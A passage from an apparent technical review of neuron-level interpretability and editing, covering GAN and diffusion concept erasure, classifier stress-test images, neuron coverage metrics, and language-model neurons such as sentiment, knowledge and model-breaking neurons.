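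A trained network estimated the layer 4 activations that would make a Progressive GAN reproduce a given photograph, and gradient descent then refined the estimate. On the generator's own images, this recovered the true activations almost exactly, with a correlation of about 99.9%. It worked much less well on real photographs. The church generator's reconstructions left out people and vehicles, and the bedroom generator's left out some decorations. Since the same procedure succeeds on generated images, the generators probably can't produce the missing objects.

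Bau and colleagues dealt with this by adapting the generator to each photograph. They kept the early layers fixed because those determine which objects appear and where. They multiplied the activations of the later layers by 1 + δ. After each edit, they spent up to 30 seconds adjusting the δ values, with a penalty on large ones, to make the output match the photograph outside the user's brush strokes. Cars and lampposts outside the strokes then stayed in the picture, although the generator still couldn't add new ones.

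To test the results, 206 online workers compared pairs of edited pictures and chose the more realistic one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose each alternative over the adapted generator.

| Alternative | Preferred to the adapted generator |
|---|---|
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with its weights fitted to the whole photograph | 33.1% |
| New object pasted in with colour matching | 16.8% |
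| New object pasted in with Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| New object pasted in with Laplacian blending | 47.2% |

Adaptation clearly helped, but the best of the older blending methods nearly tied with it, and the test covered only 20 edited images. Even a good inversion doesn't make the units more selective. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces that looked like chair legs remained.

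Wu and colleagues ran into a related problem in StyleGAN2. They could fit either the list w or each style parameter separately to a photograph. Fitting the style parameters reproduced the photograph most accurately but gave the least natural edits, and fitting w did the opposite. Each style parameter normally depends on w, so thousands of parameters fitted separately can end up in combinations that the generator never produces on its own. As a compromise, they trained a network to estimate the style parameters, then refined the estimate for only 50 steps instead of a few thousand.

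### Diffusion models

Most work on editing neurons has since moved to diffusion models. During training, the network receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to recover the originals. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it over about 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, or as few as one in the faster SDXL-Turbo. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers, which enter the network through cross-attention layers. Their "key" weights help determine which words affect each part of the picture, and their "value" weights determine what those words contribute. The network also has feed-forward blocks like those in language models. Because the same network runs at every step, changing one of its weights affects every step.

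"Neuron" means different things in this literature. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, use it for a single weight in the key and value parts of the attention layers. Their goal was to make Stable Diffusion draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. They defined a loss that is low when the model reproduces the subject in response to a made-up name while still drawing other cats normally. A weight θ counts as a "concept neuron" if

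θ × (gradient of the loss with respect to θ) > 0

which means that shrinking the weight towards zero lowers the loss. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 qualifies, because reducing it by 0.05 lowers the loss by about 0.1. A weight of −0.5 with the same gradient doesn't, because moving it towards zero raises the loss. In practice, the method adds up this product at several values of the weight and requires the total to exceed a threshold.

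Liu and colleagues then set the chosen weights, about 1.3% of those in the attention layers, to zero, and the subject appeared. Zeroing the weights for a cat and those for a wooden pot together produced both in one picture. With some further selection, the method could combine four subjects. Its pictures of four subjects matched the prompt and the photographs slightly better than those from Custom Diffusion, a fine-tuning method. The CLIP scores were 0.285 against 0.269 for the prompt and 0.653 against 0.632 for the photographs. Storing the choice of weights for one subject took 1.4 megabytes, against 72 for Custom Diffusion.

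The name "concept neuron" is misleading. Ablating the bed unit in a classifier made the network worse at recognising bedrooms, whereas ablating these weights makes the subject appear. The model had probably never seen this cat, so it is unlikely to have stored the cat in those weights. Choosing which 1.3% to delete is better understood as fitting the model to the photographs.

The researchers also report that the sets for the cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their weights in one layer, and take this as a sign that the model keeps subjects separate. But if that layer is typical, the overlap is close to what chance would produce, because two random selections of 1.3% of the weights would share about 1.3% of each selection.

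### Neurons behind copied training images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce images from their training data. A verbatim copy repeats the whole image, while a template copy repeats its layout or main parts and varies the rest. *Finding NeMo* (2024) describes a method for finding and deactivating the neurons responsible. Deactivating a small number of neurons was often enough to prevent verbatim copies, and finding them took 14.2 seconds per prompt on average. Template copies often required deactivating more neurons, which took 43.7 seconds to find.

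The method worked for most prompts, but a few template copies persisted even after it had switched off many neurons. *Finding NeMo* reports that memorisation for these prompts was spread over many neurons in various layers. Memorisation is therefore more localised for some images than for others.

Stopping a model from reproducing a training image in response to a known prompt also doesn't necessarily delete the image from the model. A differently worded prompt might still produce it, as adversarial prompts can bring back concepts that researchers have removed.

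### Removing concepts through feed-forward neurons

The same approach can remove a whole concept, such as nudity or the style of Van Gogh. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ActErase*, describe ConceptPrune, a method from 2024 that finds neurons associated with the concept in the feed-forward blocks, across several denoising steps, and sets them to zero. Their own method, ActErase, also works on the feed-forward blocks but replaces activations instead of zeroing them:

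1. Run the model on a prompt that contains the concept and on an unrelated prompt, and record the activations.
2. Score how important each activation is for each prompt, using its value and the weights attached to it.
3. Mark the activations that matter for both prompts but matter more for the one with the concept.
4. Whenever the model generates an image, replace the marked activations with their average over unrelated prompts and leave the others as they are.

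As with the register tokens, a plausible average should do less damage to the rest of the picture than zero.

Sun and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and used a detector to count exposed body parts in the results. They also generated images from 30,000 ordinary captions, using FID to measure image quality and CLIP to score how well the images matched their captions.

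| | Exposed body parts | FID (lower is better) | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 665 | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| ConceptPrune | 33 | 17.50 | 30.32 |
| ActErase | 6 | 16.65 | 30.42 |

Both methods removed most of the nudity with little damage to ordinary pictures. They differed more on adversarial prompts, which attackers design to bring a removed concept back. Across six sets of these prompts, the share that succeeded ranged from 1% to 22% against ConceptPrune and was at most about 1% against ActErase. These results fit the idea that a plausible replacement value works better than zero, but the methods also select neurons differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement value.

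ActErase intervenes while the model runs, so anyone with a copy of the model can leave out the intervention. ConceptPrune does not have this weakness.

### Directions instead of neurons

Two papers from 2026 argue that methods like these edit the wrong thing, though they disagree about what to edit instead. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, treat each column of the key and value matrices in cross-attention as a neuron. A column is a list of weights, so it has a length and a direction. They changed these columns in three ways and asked the model to draw a cat:

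- Halving every column's length had almost no effect on the cat.
- Rotating all the columns together, which keeps the angles between them, changed what the word "cat" produced.
- Rotating each column separately, which changes those angles, badly damaged the images.

They conclude that a concept depends mainly on the directions of neurons, and that the model's general ability to draw depends on the angles between them. Most earlier edits add something to the weights and so disturb lengths, directions and angles at once. Their method instead multiplies a weight matrix W by a single rotation P, chosen to minimise

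‖PWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

Here C₁ holds the text encodings of the concepts to remove, C\* those of their replacements, and C₀ those of the concepts to keep. The first term is small when the rotated layer gives the same output for a removed concept as the original layer gave for its replacement. The second is small when the output for the concepts to keep is the same as before. A standard matrix decomposition gives the best rotation without training. To remove many concepts at once, the researchers use a variant that acts on the whole set of directions the concepts span.

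The researchers removed each of five object classes separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP then recognised the removed class in an average of 4.6% of images, down from 98.1%, while recognition of other classes stayed at 98.7%. The best additive method, which adds to the weights, left the removed class recognisable in 14.0% of images. The gap between the two methods was smaller when the researchers removed 100 celebrities at once, which took 4.3 seconds. A detector recognised the removed celebrities in 3.4% of images, against 5.2% for the best additive method, and other celebrities in 94.4%, against 92.7%.

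So rotation is a good way to edit these matrices, but it is much less clear that the experiment counts against removing neurons. The experiment used only one concept, and halving every column keeps their relative lengths the same. Setting one column to zero removes both its direction and its length, and none of the three changes in the experiment did that. The columns also differ from the feed-forward neurons that ConceptPrune removes, and Sun and colleagues leave both ConceptPrune and ActErase out of their main comparisons.

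### Sparse autoencoder features

The other objection is that neurons are polysemantic. If one neuron contributes to both churches and trees, ablating it to remove churches will also damage trees. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, therefore edit features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a set of patterns, called features, and represents a layer's activations for each input as a sum of only a few of them. It can learn more features than the layer has units, so each feature is more likely to represent one thing.

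Suppose a layer has two units. A church adds (2, 1) to their activations and a tree adds (1, 2), so a picture with both gives (3, 3). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 3), which matches neither a church nor a tree. Removing the church feature subtracts (2, 1) and leaves (1, 2), the tree's activations.

Xiahou and colleagues used autoencoders that others had already trained on four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo. To find the features for a concept, they compared prompts with and without it:

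relevance = feature's share of all feature activation with the concept − its share without it

They picked the block with the most relevant feature and kept every feature in that block with at least 20% of the top score. They multiplied the top feature's activation by a negative number, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and the others by proportionally smaller ones. Then they trained the block's own weights to reproduce the corrected output. The resulting model doesn't need the autoencoder, so a user can't undo the edit by removing it.

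They compared this method with ConceptPrune and SAEUron, an earlier method that changes autoencoder features while the model runs. The target concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Each cell gives the share of images in which a classifier no longer found the concept, followed by the FID in brackets. The FID seems to measure how far the edited model's images of other things are from the unedited model's, since a method that changed almost nothing scored below 1.

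| Model | ConceptPrune (neurons) | SAEUron (features) | Concept Acupuncturist (features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 38.8% (27.3) | 43.7% (27.9) | 80.0% (29.8) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 45.0% (37.4) | 22.9% (27.8) | 69.1% (30.5) |
| SDXL | 77.9% (197.3) | 42.1% (47.4) | 89.2% (43.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51.3% (81.1) | 97.4% (266.8) | 95.4% (82.3) |

The new method removed far more of the concepts than ConceptPrune in every setting. In SDXL it also damaged other pictures much less, as one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic. Some of the absolute figures need careful interpretation, because the classifier failed to detect Van Gogh's style in 58% of the one-step images even before any edit.

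Suppressing features also had side effects. Suppressing nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture, and suppressing Van Gogh's style could alter the main subject. Not every concept could be removed through a single feature. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches was not enough to remove churches. When Xiahou and colleagues removed parachutes from a model after removing churches, the success rate for removing churches fell from 80% to 64%, because both concepts depended on the same block.

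### What defenders of neuron-level editing can reply

In two of the four settings, one-step SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune disturbed other pictures no more than the new method did. It also removed less of the target there, so it might do more damage if made to remove as much. But SAEUron's results weaken the general case for using features. SAEUron removed less of the target than ConceptPrune in two settings, and its one high removal score, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, came with by far the most damage to other pictures.

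The two leading methods differ in how they edit as well as what they edit. ConceptPrune sets neurons to zero, while Concept Acupuncturist pushes features well past zero in the opposite direction and then retrains a block to match. Either step might account for much of the gain. ActErase also shows that editing feed-forward activations can remove a concept almost completely while keeping ordinary pictures near their original quality, although its test used a different model and different prompts.

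ConceptPrune, which removes neurons, resisted adversarial and other risky prompts better than Concept Acupuncturist. With SDXL-Turbo running in four steps, such prompts produced nudity 2.8% of the time after ConceptPrune, 8.6% after Concept Acupuncturist, and 30.6% with the unedited model. In a test of all four concepts, the figures were 8.3% for ConceptPrune and 12.9% for Concept Acupuncturist. Xiahou and colleagues attribute ConceptPrune's advantage to its direct zeroing of the neurons.

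They also compared how precisely each method changed the model's internal features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Concept Acupuncturist scored 0.90 on one such measure and ConceptPrune 0.58. The researchers acknowledge that this measure may favour methods based on autoencoders, because an autoencoder defines the features being counted.

Single channels can give precise control in at least some generators, such as StyleGAN2. But StyleGAN2's face generator generates only faces, while a text-to-image model has to generate almost anything and may have to reuse its neurons more. Researchers could test whether this reuse limits neuron-level editing by running the Concept Acupuncturist procedure twice on the same block, once with autoencoder features and once with neurons ranked by the same relevance score, and comparing the damage at equal rates of removal.

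## Making test images for classifiers from their units

Researchers can also use StyleGAN2's single-attribute channels to test a classifier. If using one to add glasses to a face raises the classifier's age estimate, the classifier is responding to the glasses or to something that changes with them. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary test pictures wouldn't show this.

### Training a generator to explain a classifier

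An ordinary generator may leave out details that a classifier uses, such as the signs of disease in a picture of a retina. *Explaining in Style* (2021) therefore introduces StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN2 generator to suit one classifier.

An encoder network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, w. The generator is trained to rebuild the photograph from w and the classifier's output for the photograph. Besides the usual GAN training, it is penalized for differences between the rebuilt picture and the original, and for differences between the classifier's outputs for the two.

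A search then looks for the style channels that most affect the classifier's decision. To find channels that make pictures look more like class y, for example "dog", it works as follows:

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. In each picture, raise and lower every style channel separately, and record how much the score for y changes.
3. Average the changes over all pictures. Discard any channel that increases the score in both directions, then select the channel and direction with the largest average increase.
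4. Set aside the pictures whose score this change raised by more than a fixed threshold, and repeat the search with the rest.

Setting pictures aside directs the search toward channels that affect the remaining pictures, rather than more channels that work on the same ones.

The researchers tested StylEx on classifiers with at least 95% accuracy. For each classifier, they counted how many decisions on 1,000 random pictures they could flip by changing up to ten channels. They compared StylEx with two methods that use an ordinary StyleGAN2. One used StylEx's search, and the other followed Wu and colleagues in ranking channels by how much their values differ between the classes.

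| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, search by effect | Ordinary generator, ranking by difference between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face, as perceived | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face, as perceived | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

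The last two columns differ only in how the channels were chosen. A channel can differ strongly between two classes and still have little influence on the classifier, just as a unit can track a concept that the network doesn't use. The search has some built-in advantage because it selects channels by their effect on the classifier.

Training the generator with the classifier mattered little for faces but a great deal for leaves and retinas. Without that training, the retina generator produced only images of healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten channels rarely flipped the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped 94% of decisions.

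### Whether the intended change caused the new decision

Editing a generated picture may change more than intended. Suppose a channel adds glasses and also deepens the wrinkles around the eyes. If the classifier then estimates a higher age, the edit doesn't show which change was responsible.

*Explaining in Style* addresses this with a user study. Participants saw two animations of the same channel changing, then picked which of two further animations showed that channel. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx's channels, depending on the classifier, and 65% to 91% of the time with the channels from the ranking by Wu and colleagues.

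Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top channel of the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". This shows that the main change is consistent and easy to recognise, but it doesn't rule out a fainter second change, because the researchers asked only about the most prominent one.

StylEx rewards its generator for reproducing the classifier's output, and the generator could in principle do this with patterns too faint to see, like those in adversarial images. This is unlikely for the two face classifiers, because an ordinary generator trained without access to the classifier allowed almost as many flips. The retina results lack this evidence because the ordinary generator produced no flips, but the strongest retinal attributes did match known signs of the disease.

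A classifier may be right to change its decision even when an edit changes only one attribute. If the edit adds disease spots to a healthy leaf, the classifier should answer "sick". Adding glasses to a face doesn't make the person older, so a higher age estimate is probably a bias. *Explaining in Style* stresses that its pictures show what changes the classifier's output, which may differ from what changes the true label. Someone would have to label the edited pictures to count the classifier's errors.

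A stricter test would be to photograph the same people with and without glasses. Doing this for every possible attribute would be slow, but researchers can use StylEx to choose which ones to test.

### Adding noise to objects and backgrounds

Another way to limit unintended changes is to disturb only one region of a real photograph. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this to test whether classifiers recognise an object by its own features or by its surroundings.

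They used units to find the regions. The units came from the last layer before the output of a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images, because people find the units of such networks easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units with the highest

importance = mean activation on pictures predicted as the class × weight from the unit to the class

The weight here is the gradient of the class's score, so this is the contribution score (activation × gradient) averaged over pictures.

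Five online workers judged each unit. They saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A unit counted as "core" if most of them chose the main object and as "spurious" if most chose either of the others. Of the 1,160 units judged (counting a unit once for each class it was selected for), 160 were spurious, including all five units selected for each of the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

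For each unit, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most. The unit's activation map served as a mask m, with values near 1 where the unit was active and near 0 elsewhere. In a second study, workers compared the most and least activating of these pictures for each spurious unit. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers thought that the maps highlighted the same thing in both. The researchers added random noise z to each picture x:

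noisy picture = x + σ(z × m)

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.25, a person could still see what was in the picture. Singla and Feizi chose noise over filling the region with black because ImageNet classifiers haven't been trained on pictures with black regions. With a black region, accuracy might fall because the picture is strange and not because the feature is missing. Setting units to zero has the same problem.

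They used the masks to test an ordinary ResNet-50, but the units that located the features came from a different network. The ResNet-50 was 95.4% accurate on pictures of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

Of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, 34 had some spurious region where noise did at least 20% more damage than on some core region. The criterion is lenient, because a class can meet it if just one part of the object is unimportant to the classifier. To check whether the spurious regions had simply received more noise, the researchers made the amounts similar, and the results followed the same trends.

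### Making the regions comparable

Across four classifiers, Singla and Feizi found that noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, point out that this comparison measured the two accuracies on different sets of pictures, and that the core and spurious masks could overlap.

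They extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and used the same pictures for both measurements. They also enlarged the core masks, which often missed part of the object, and treated everything outside them as spurious.

A classifier that tolerates noise well will show only a small difference between the two conditions, whatever it relies on. To correct for this, let c be its accuracy with noise outside the object, s its accuracy with noise on the object, and a the average of the two. Then

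relative core sensitivity = (c − s) / (2 × the smaller of a and 1 − a)

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a classifier with that average. A classifier with c = 80% and s = 60% averages 70%, so it scores 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33. One with c = 95% and s = 85% has a smaller gap but scores higher, at 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5.

Among 42 models, convolutional networks scored 0.41 on average and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers rely more on surroundings. The masks might contribute to this difference, because they come from the units of a convolutional network. If a transformer recognises an object by parts that this network doesn't use, those parts may fall outside the mask, and noise on them would be counted as noise on the surroundings. Enlarging the masks reduces this problem but may not remove it.

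Accuracy on unaltered pictures predicted these results poorly. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by only 0.37 points on those pictures but by 9.23 points on pictures with noise outside the object.

Singla and colleagues also used the masks in training. They added noise outside the object in some training batches and penalised the network when changes to those pixels affected its loss. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.9% on pictures with noise outside the object, and from 74.4% to 75.0% on unaltered pictures. Surroundings can still be useful evidence, so the aim is not to make classifiers ignore them altogether. For example, a bright flame can hide a matchstick but is then good evidence that there is one.

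### Pictures generated from neuron descriptions

Both methods so far start with an existing picture. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) generate new ones to find pictures that CLIP misclassifies because one of its neurons responds to unrelated concepts. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best.

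Ablating a single neuron in CLIP reveals little, because other neurons carry the same information. The researchers instead measured what each neuron contributes to the output through later attention layers. For a typical neuron, this contribution mattered in fewer than 2% of pictures. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same way, so they could describe each contribution as a weighted sum of words or phrases. One neuron's description included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

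Researchers used descriptions of relevant neurons to write captions for five pairs of classes. Each caption combined an object from the correct class with things CLIP might associate with the other class. A text-to-image model generated images from the captions, and CLIP misclassified between 5% and 23% of them, depending on the pair.

The main control repeated the procedure with random neurons, and on average at most 1.3 of every 100 pictures fooled CLIP. Two other controls chose words without this analysis of contributions. One used the overall effect of intervening on each neuron and averaged at most 6.3. The other used words that CLIP rates as similar to the difference between the two classes and averaged at most 5.0. The new method had the highest average for every pair, but its lead wasn't always clear. For birds mistaken for frogs, an average of 8.0 of its pictures fooled CLIP, compared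 with 5.0 for similar words, and the results varied considerably over the three runs.

Gandelsman and colleagues removed pictures by hand if they showed an object from the wrong class or lacked one from the right class. This check is needed because text-to-image models don't always follow a caption, and CLIP's answer of "truck" would be correct if the picture contained one. The check doesn't show which part of the scene caused a mistake. Heatmaps attributed the wrong answers mainly to the added objects, but removing those objects and classifying the pictures again would be a more direct test.

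The researchers suggest that developers could use such pictures to find weaknesses in advance and possibly fine-tune a model to avoid them.

### Neuron coverage in software testing

Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on learned weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input could run all the code of most networks they tested while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed a different measure:

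neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input / all neurons

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. If four of a network's six neurons exceed 0 but only one exceeds 0.75, coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

DeepXplore starts with unlabelled inputs and several networks trained for the same task. It uses gradients to alter each input so that more neurons activate and the networks disagree. Disagreement replaces human labels, because if one network classifies an image as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one must be wrong. Users can add constraints to keep the inputs realistic. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a road, but turned right into a guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

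Pei and colleagues report finding thousands of errors in 15 networks. Their test inputs covered about 34% more neurons than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%. The method looks for inputs on which the networks disagree, so it can't find a mistake that all of them share.

Neuron coverage also treats every neuron as equally important. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, instead look for the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions. Their method, DeepImportance, starts with the output score, divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to activation × weight, and repeats this layer by layer. Suppose a neuron with a score of 6 receives input from two others, one with activation 2 and weight 1, the other with activation 1 and weight 4. The products are 2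 and 4, so the less active neuron receives 4 of the 6 points.

DeepImportance adds up these scores over the training data, selects the top neurons and groups each one's activations into a few typical ranges. It then measures what share of the possible combinations of ranges a test set covers. If three neurons have two, three and two ranges, there are 12 combinations, and a test set that produces six of them has 50% coverage. The measure evaluates a test set but doesn't create the inputs.

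### Whether higher coverage makes better tests

A search for inputs that both fool a network and raise coverage may find faults mainly because it is designed to fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this explains many of the faults credited to high coverage.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied this question in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using eight networks that recognise digits, classify small pictures or steer cars. To raise coverage, they added a term to two standard adversarial attacks that spreads activation more evenly over a layer's neurons. They varied the settings to create 2,095 test sets, together containing over 200,000 images. They examined how coverage related to three desirable properties, with 64 results for each property.

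| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| How often the images fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, by automatic measures such as FID | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers are spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage was therefore rarely associated with better tests and often with worse ones. The added term probably competes with the attack, so the search is less effective at fooling the network when it must also even out the activations. The study counts only successful adversarial attacks as defects, and other kinds of fault might relate to coverage differently.

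Other studies question the value of coverage, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes work by Yan and colleagues, who retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-driven search and found that higher coverage didn't bring a matching improvement in quality. Researchers have continued to propose new measures. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review one that works layer by layer and accounts for the distribution of activations.

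Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't show that neuron coverage is useless. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, because inputs can activate more neurons without being realistic or exposing more mistakes.

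## Neurons that steer or break language models

Setting one unit of a language model to a fixed value can change the tone of a whole review, and zeroing a handful of neurons can reduce the output to strings of backslashes. People call both kinds of neuron critical. A neuron that controls sentiment matters for one property of the text, and the model may write fluently without it. The model can't write at all without the second kind, but those neurons may not represent anything about language.

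### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next one. It received no star ratings or other sentiment labels.

The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the network and trained a simple classifier on the values its units had at the end of each review. One unit tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two clear clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

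The same unit influenced the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1 throughout generation, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, the network produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Every sample generated at −1 contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise. The evidence is a set of sample reviews, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

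In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether the sentiment unit was necessary by removing it from a sentiment classifier's inputs. Accuracy barely changed, and in some cases it improved. A classifier that used 100 random units did better than one that used only the sentiment unit.

These results are compatible with the original ones. The gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the sentiment unit is available, but they could still carry the same information. If five units each classified 80% of reviews correctly and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 94% of the time, so a classifier could lose a single unit with 92% accuracy and still do well. Real units make overlapping mistakes, which makes combining them less effective, but the network has thousands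 of units to combine.

A person can therefore read sentiment from one unit even if the network has the same information elsewhere. Forcing the unit can also work despite this redundancy, as with the bed units in the toy classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from a classifier's input, so their result doesn't show whether the network needs that unit to keep a review's tone consistent as it writes.

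### Finding neurons shared by translation networks

Finding the sentiment unit relied on labelled reviews. Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), who are not the network dissection team, looked for important neurons without labels in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that if separately trained networks all develop a similar neuron, it is probably useful for translation.

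One method records every neuron's activations on the same sentences in several networks. A neuron's score is its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. For example, a neuron that correlates at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 with three neurons in a second network scores 0.9. Other versions combine the correlations differently or try to predict the neuron's activations from those of all the neurons in another network.

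Zeroing neurons from the top of the ranking damaged translations much more than zeroing neurons from the bottom. Some of the top neurons tracked recognisable properties, such as a word's position in the sentence or whether it was inside brackets.

To control translations, the researchers used grammatical labels to find neurons that predicted a property such as tense, then changed those neurons' activations. They changed the tense in up to 67% of cases, but had less success with number and gender. Other neurons carrying the same property may have counteracted the change, though the success rates alone can't confirm this.

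### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that express single facts. They gave the language model BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each feed-forward neuron's contribution to the correct answer by adding up gradients, much as Wang, Liu and colleagues later did for sets of neurons in vision transformers. Because a high-scoring neuron may be responding to the wording instead of the fact, they kept only neurons that scored highly across many paraphrases of the same fact.

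About four neurons per fact remained. Setting their activations to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by about 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 80% would fall to about 57%, and the model would still give the right answer. The researchers also tried to replace facts by changing the weights through which these neurons affect the output, and succeeded in about a third of cases.

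The term "knowledge neuron" may overstate what these neurons store. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". The method also found neurons for grammar, and editing them had similar effects. They argue that these neurons store patterns of word choice, which may be much less than knowing a fact.

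### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. They used causal tracing, which first adds noise to the words that name the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in one part of the model at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer seems to carry the fact.

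For each fact, they also edited the feed-forward weights in different layers and measured how well the model learned a replacement. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Some layers were better for editing in general, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did. In one variant of the task, tracing helped to predict success, but still much less than the choice of layer.

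The result is less strange if we consider tracing and editing separately. Tracing finds activations that help the model give its current answer, while editing needs a place where a change can make it give a new one. That place can be a later layer, which can override a fact that an earlier layer supplied.

Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, so their result doesn't directly test the neurons that Dai and colleagues found. But it means that finding a fact's neurons isn't enough to justify editing them.

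### Later work on control

More recent studies have linked groups of neurons to other properties. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) describes work by Yihong Liu and colleagues (2025) on neurons linked to particular types of fact. The information was spread over many neurons, different types of fact shared neurons, and deactivating the neurons for one type could affect another. This makes it unlikely that each fact has a few neurons of its own.

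Gong and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that respond to an unusually large number of concepts. According to Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, amplifying these neurons strongly changed a model's behaviour, while masking them had only a modest effect. A neuron can therefore be a good place to intervene even if the model rarely depends on it.

Refusing harmful requests involves larger sets of neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which 5% of neurons accounted for 90% of a model's safety performance. In a model with 350,000 feed-forward neurons, 5% would be 17,500, which is still selective but far more than the single unit for sentiment. Other researchers steer with sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

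### A few neurons that break a model

Qin and colleagues looked for neurons whose removal damages everything a language model does. They measured the damage with perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model gives the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

Their search has two stages:

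1. Take one short text and add strong random noise to the numbers that represent it. Repeat this 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their activations change on average.
2. Set the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

They applied it to 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them.

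| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.2 | 95,100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
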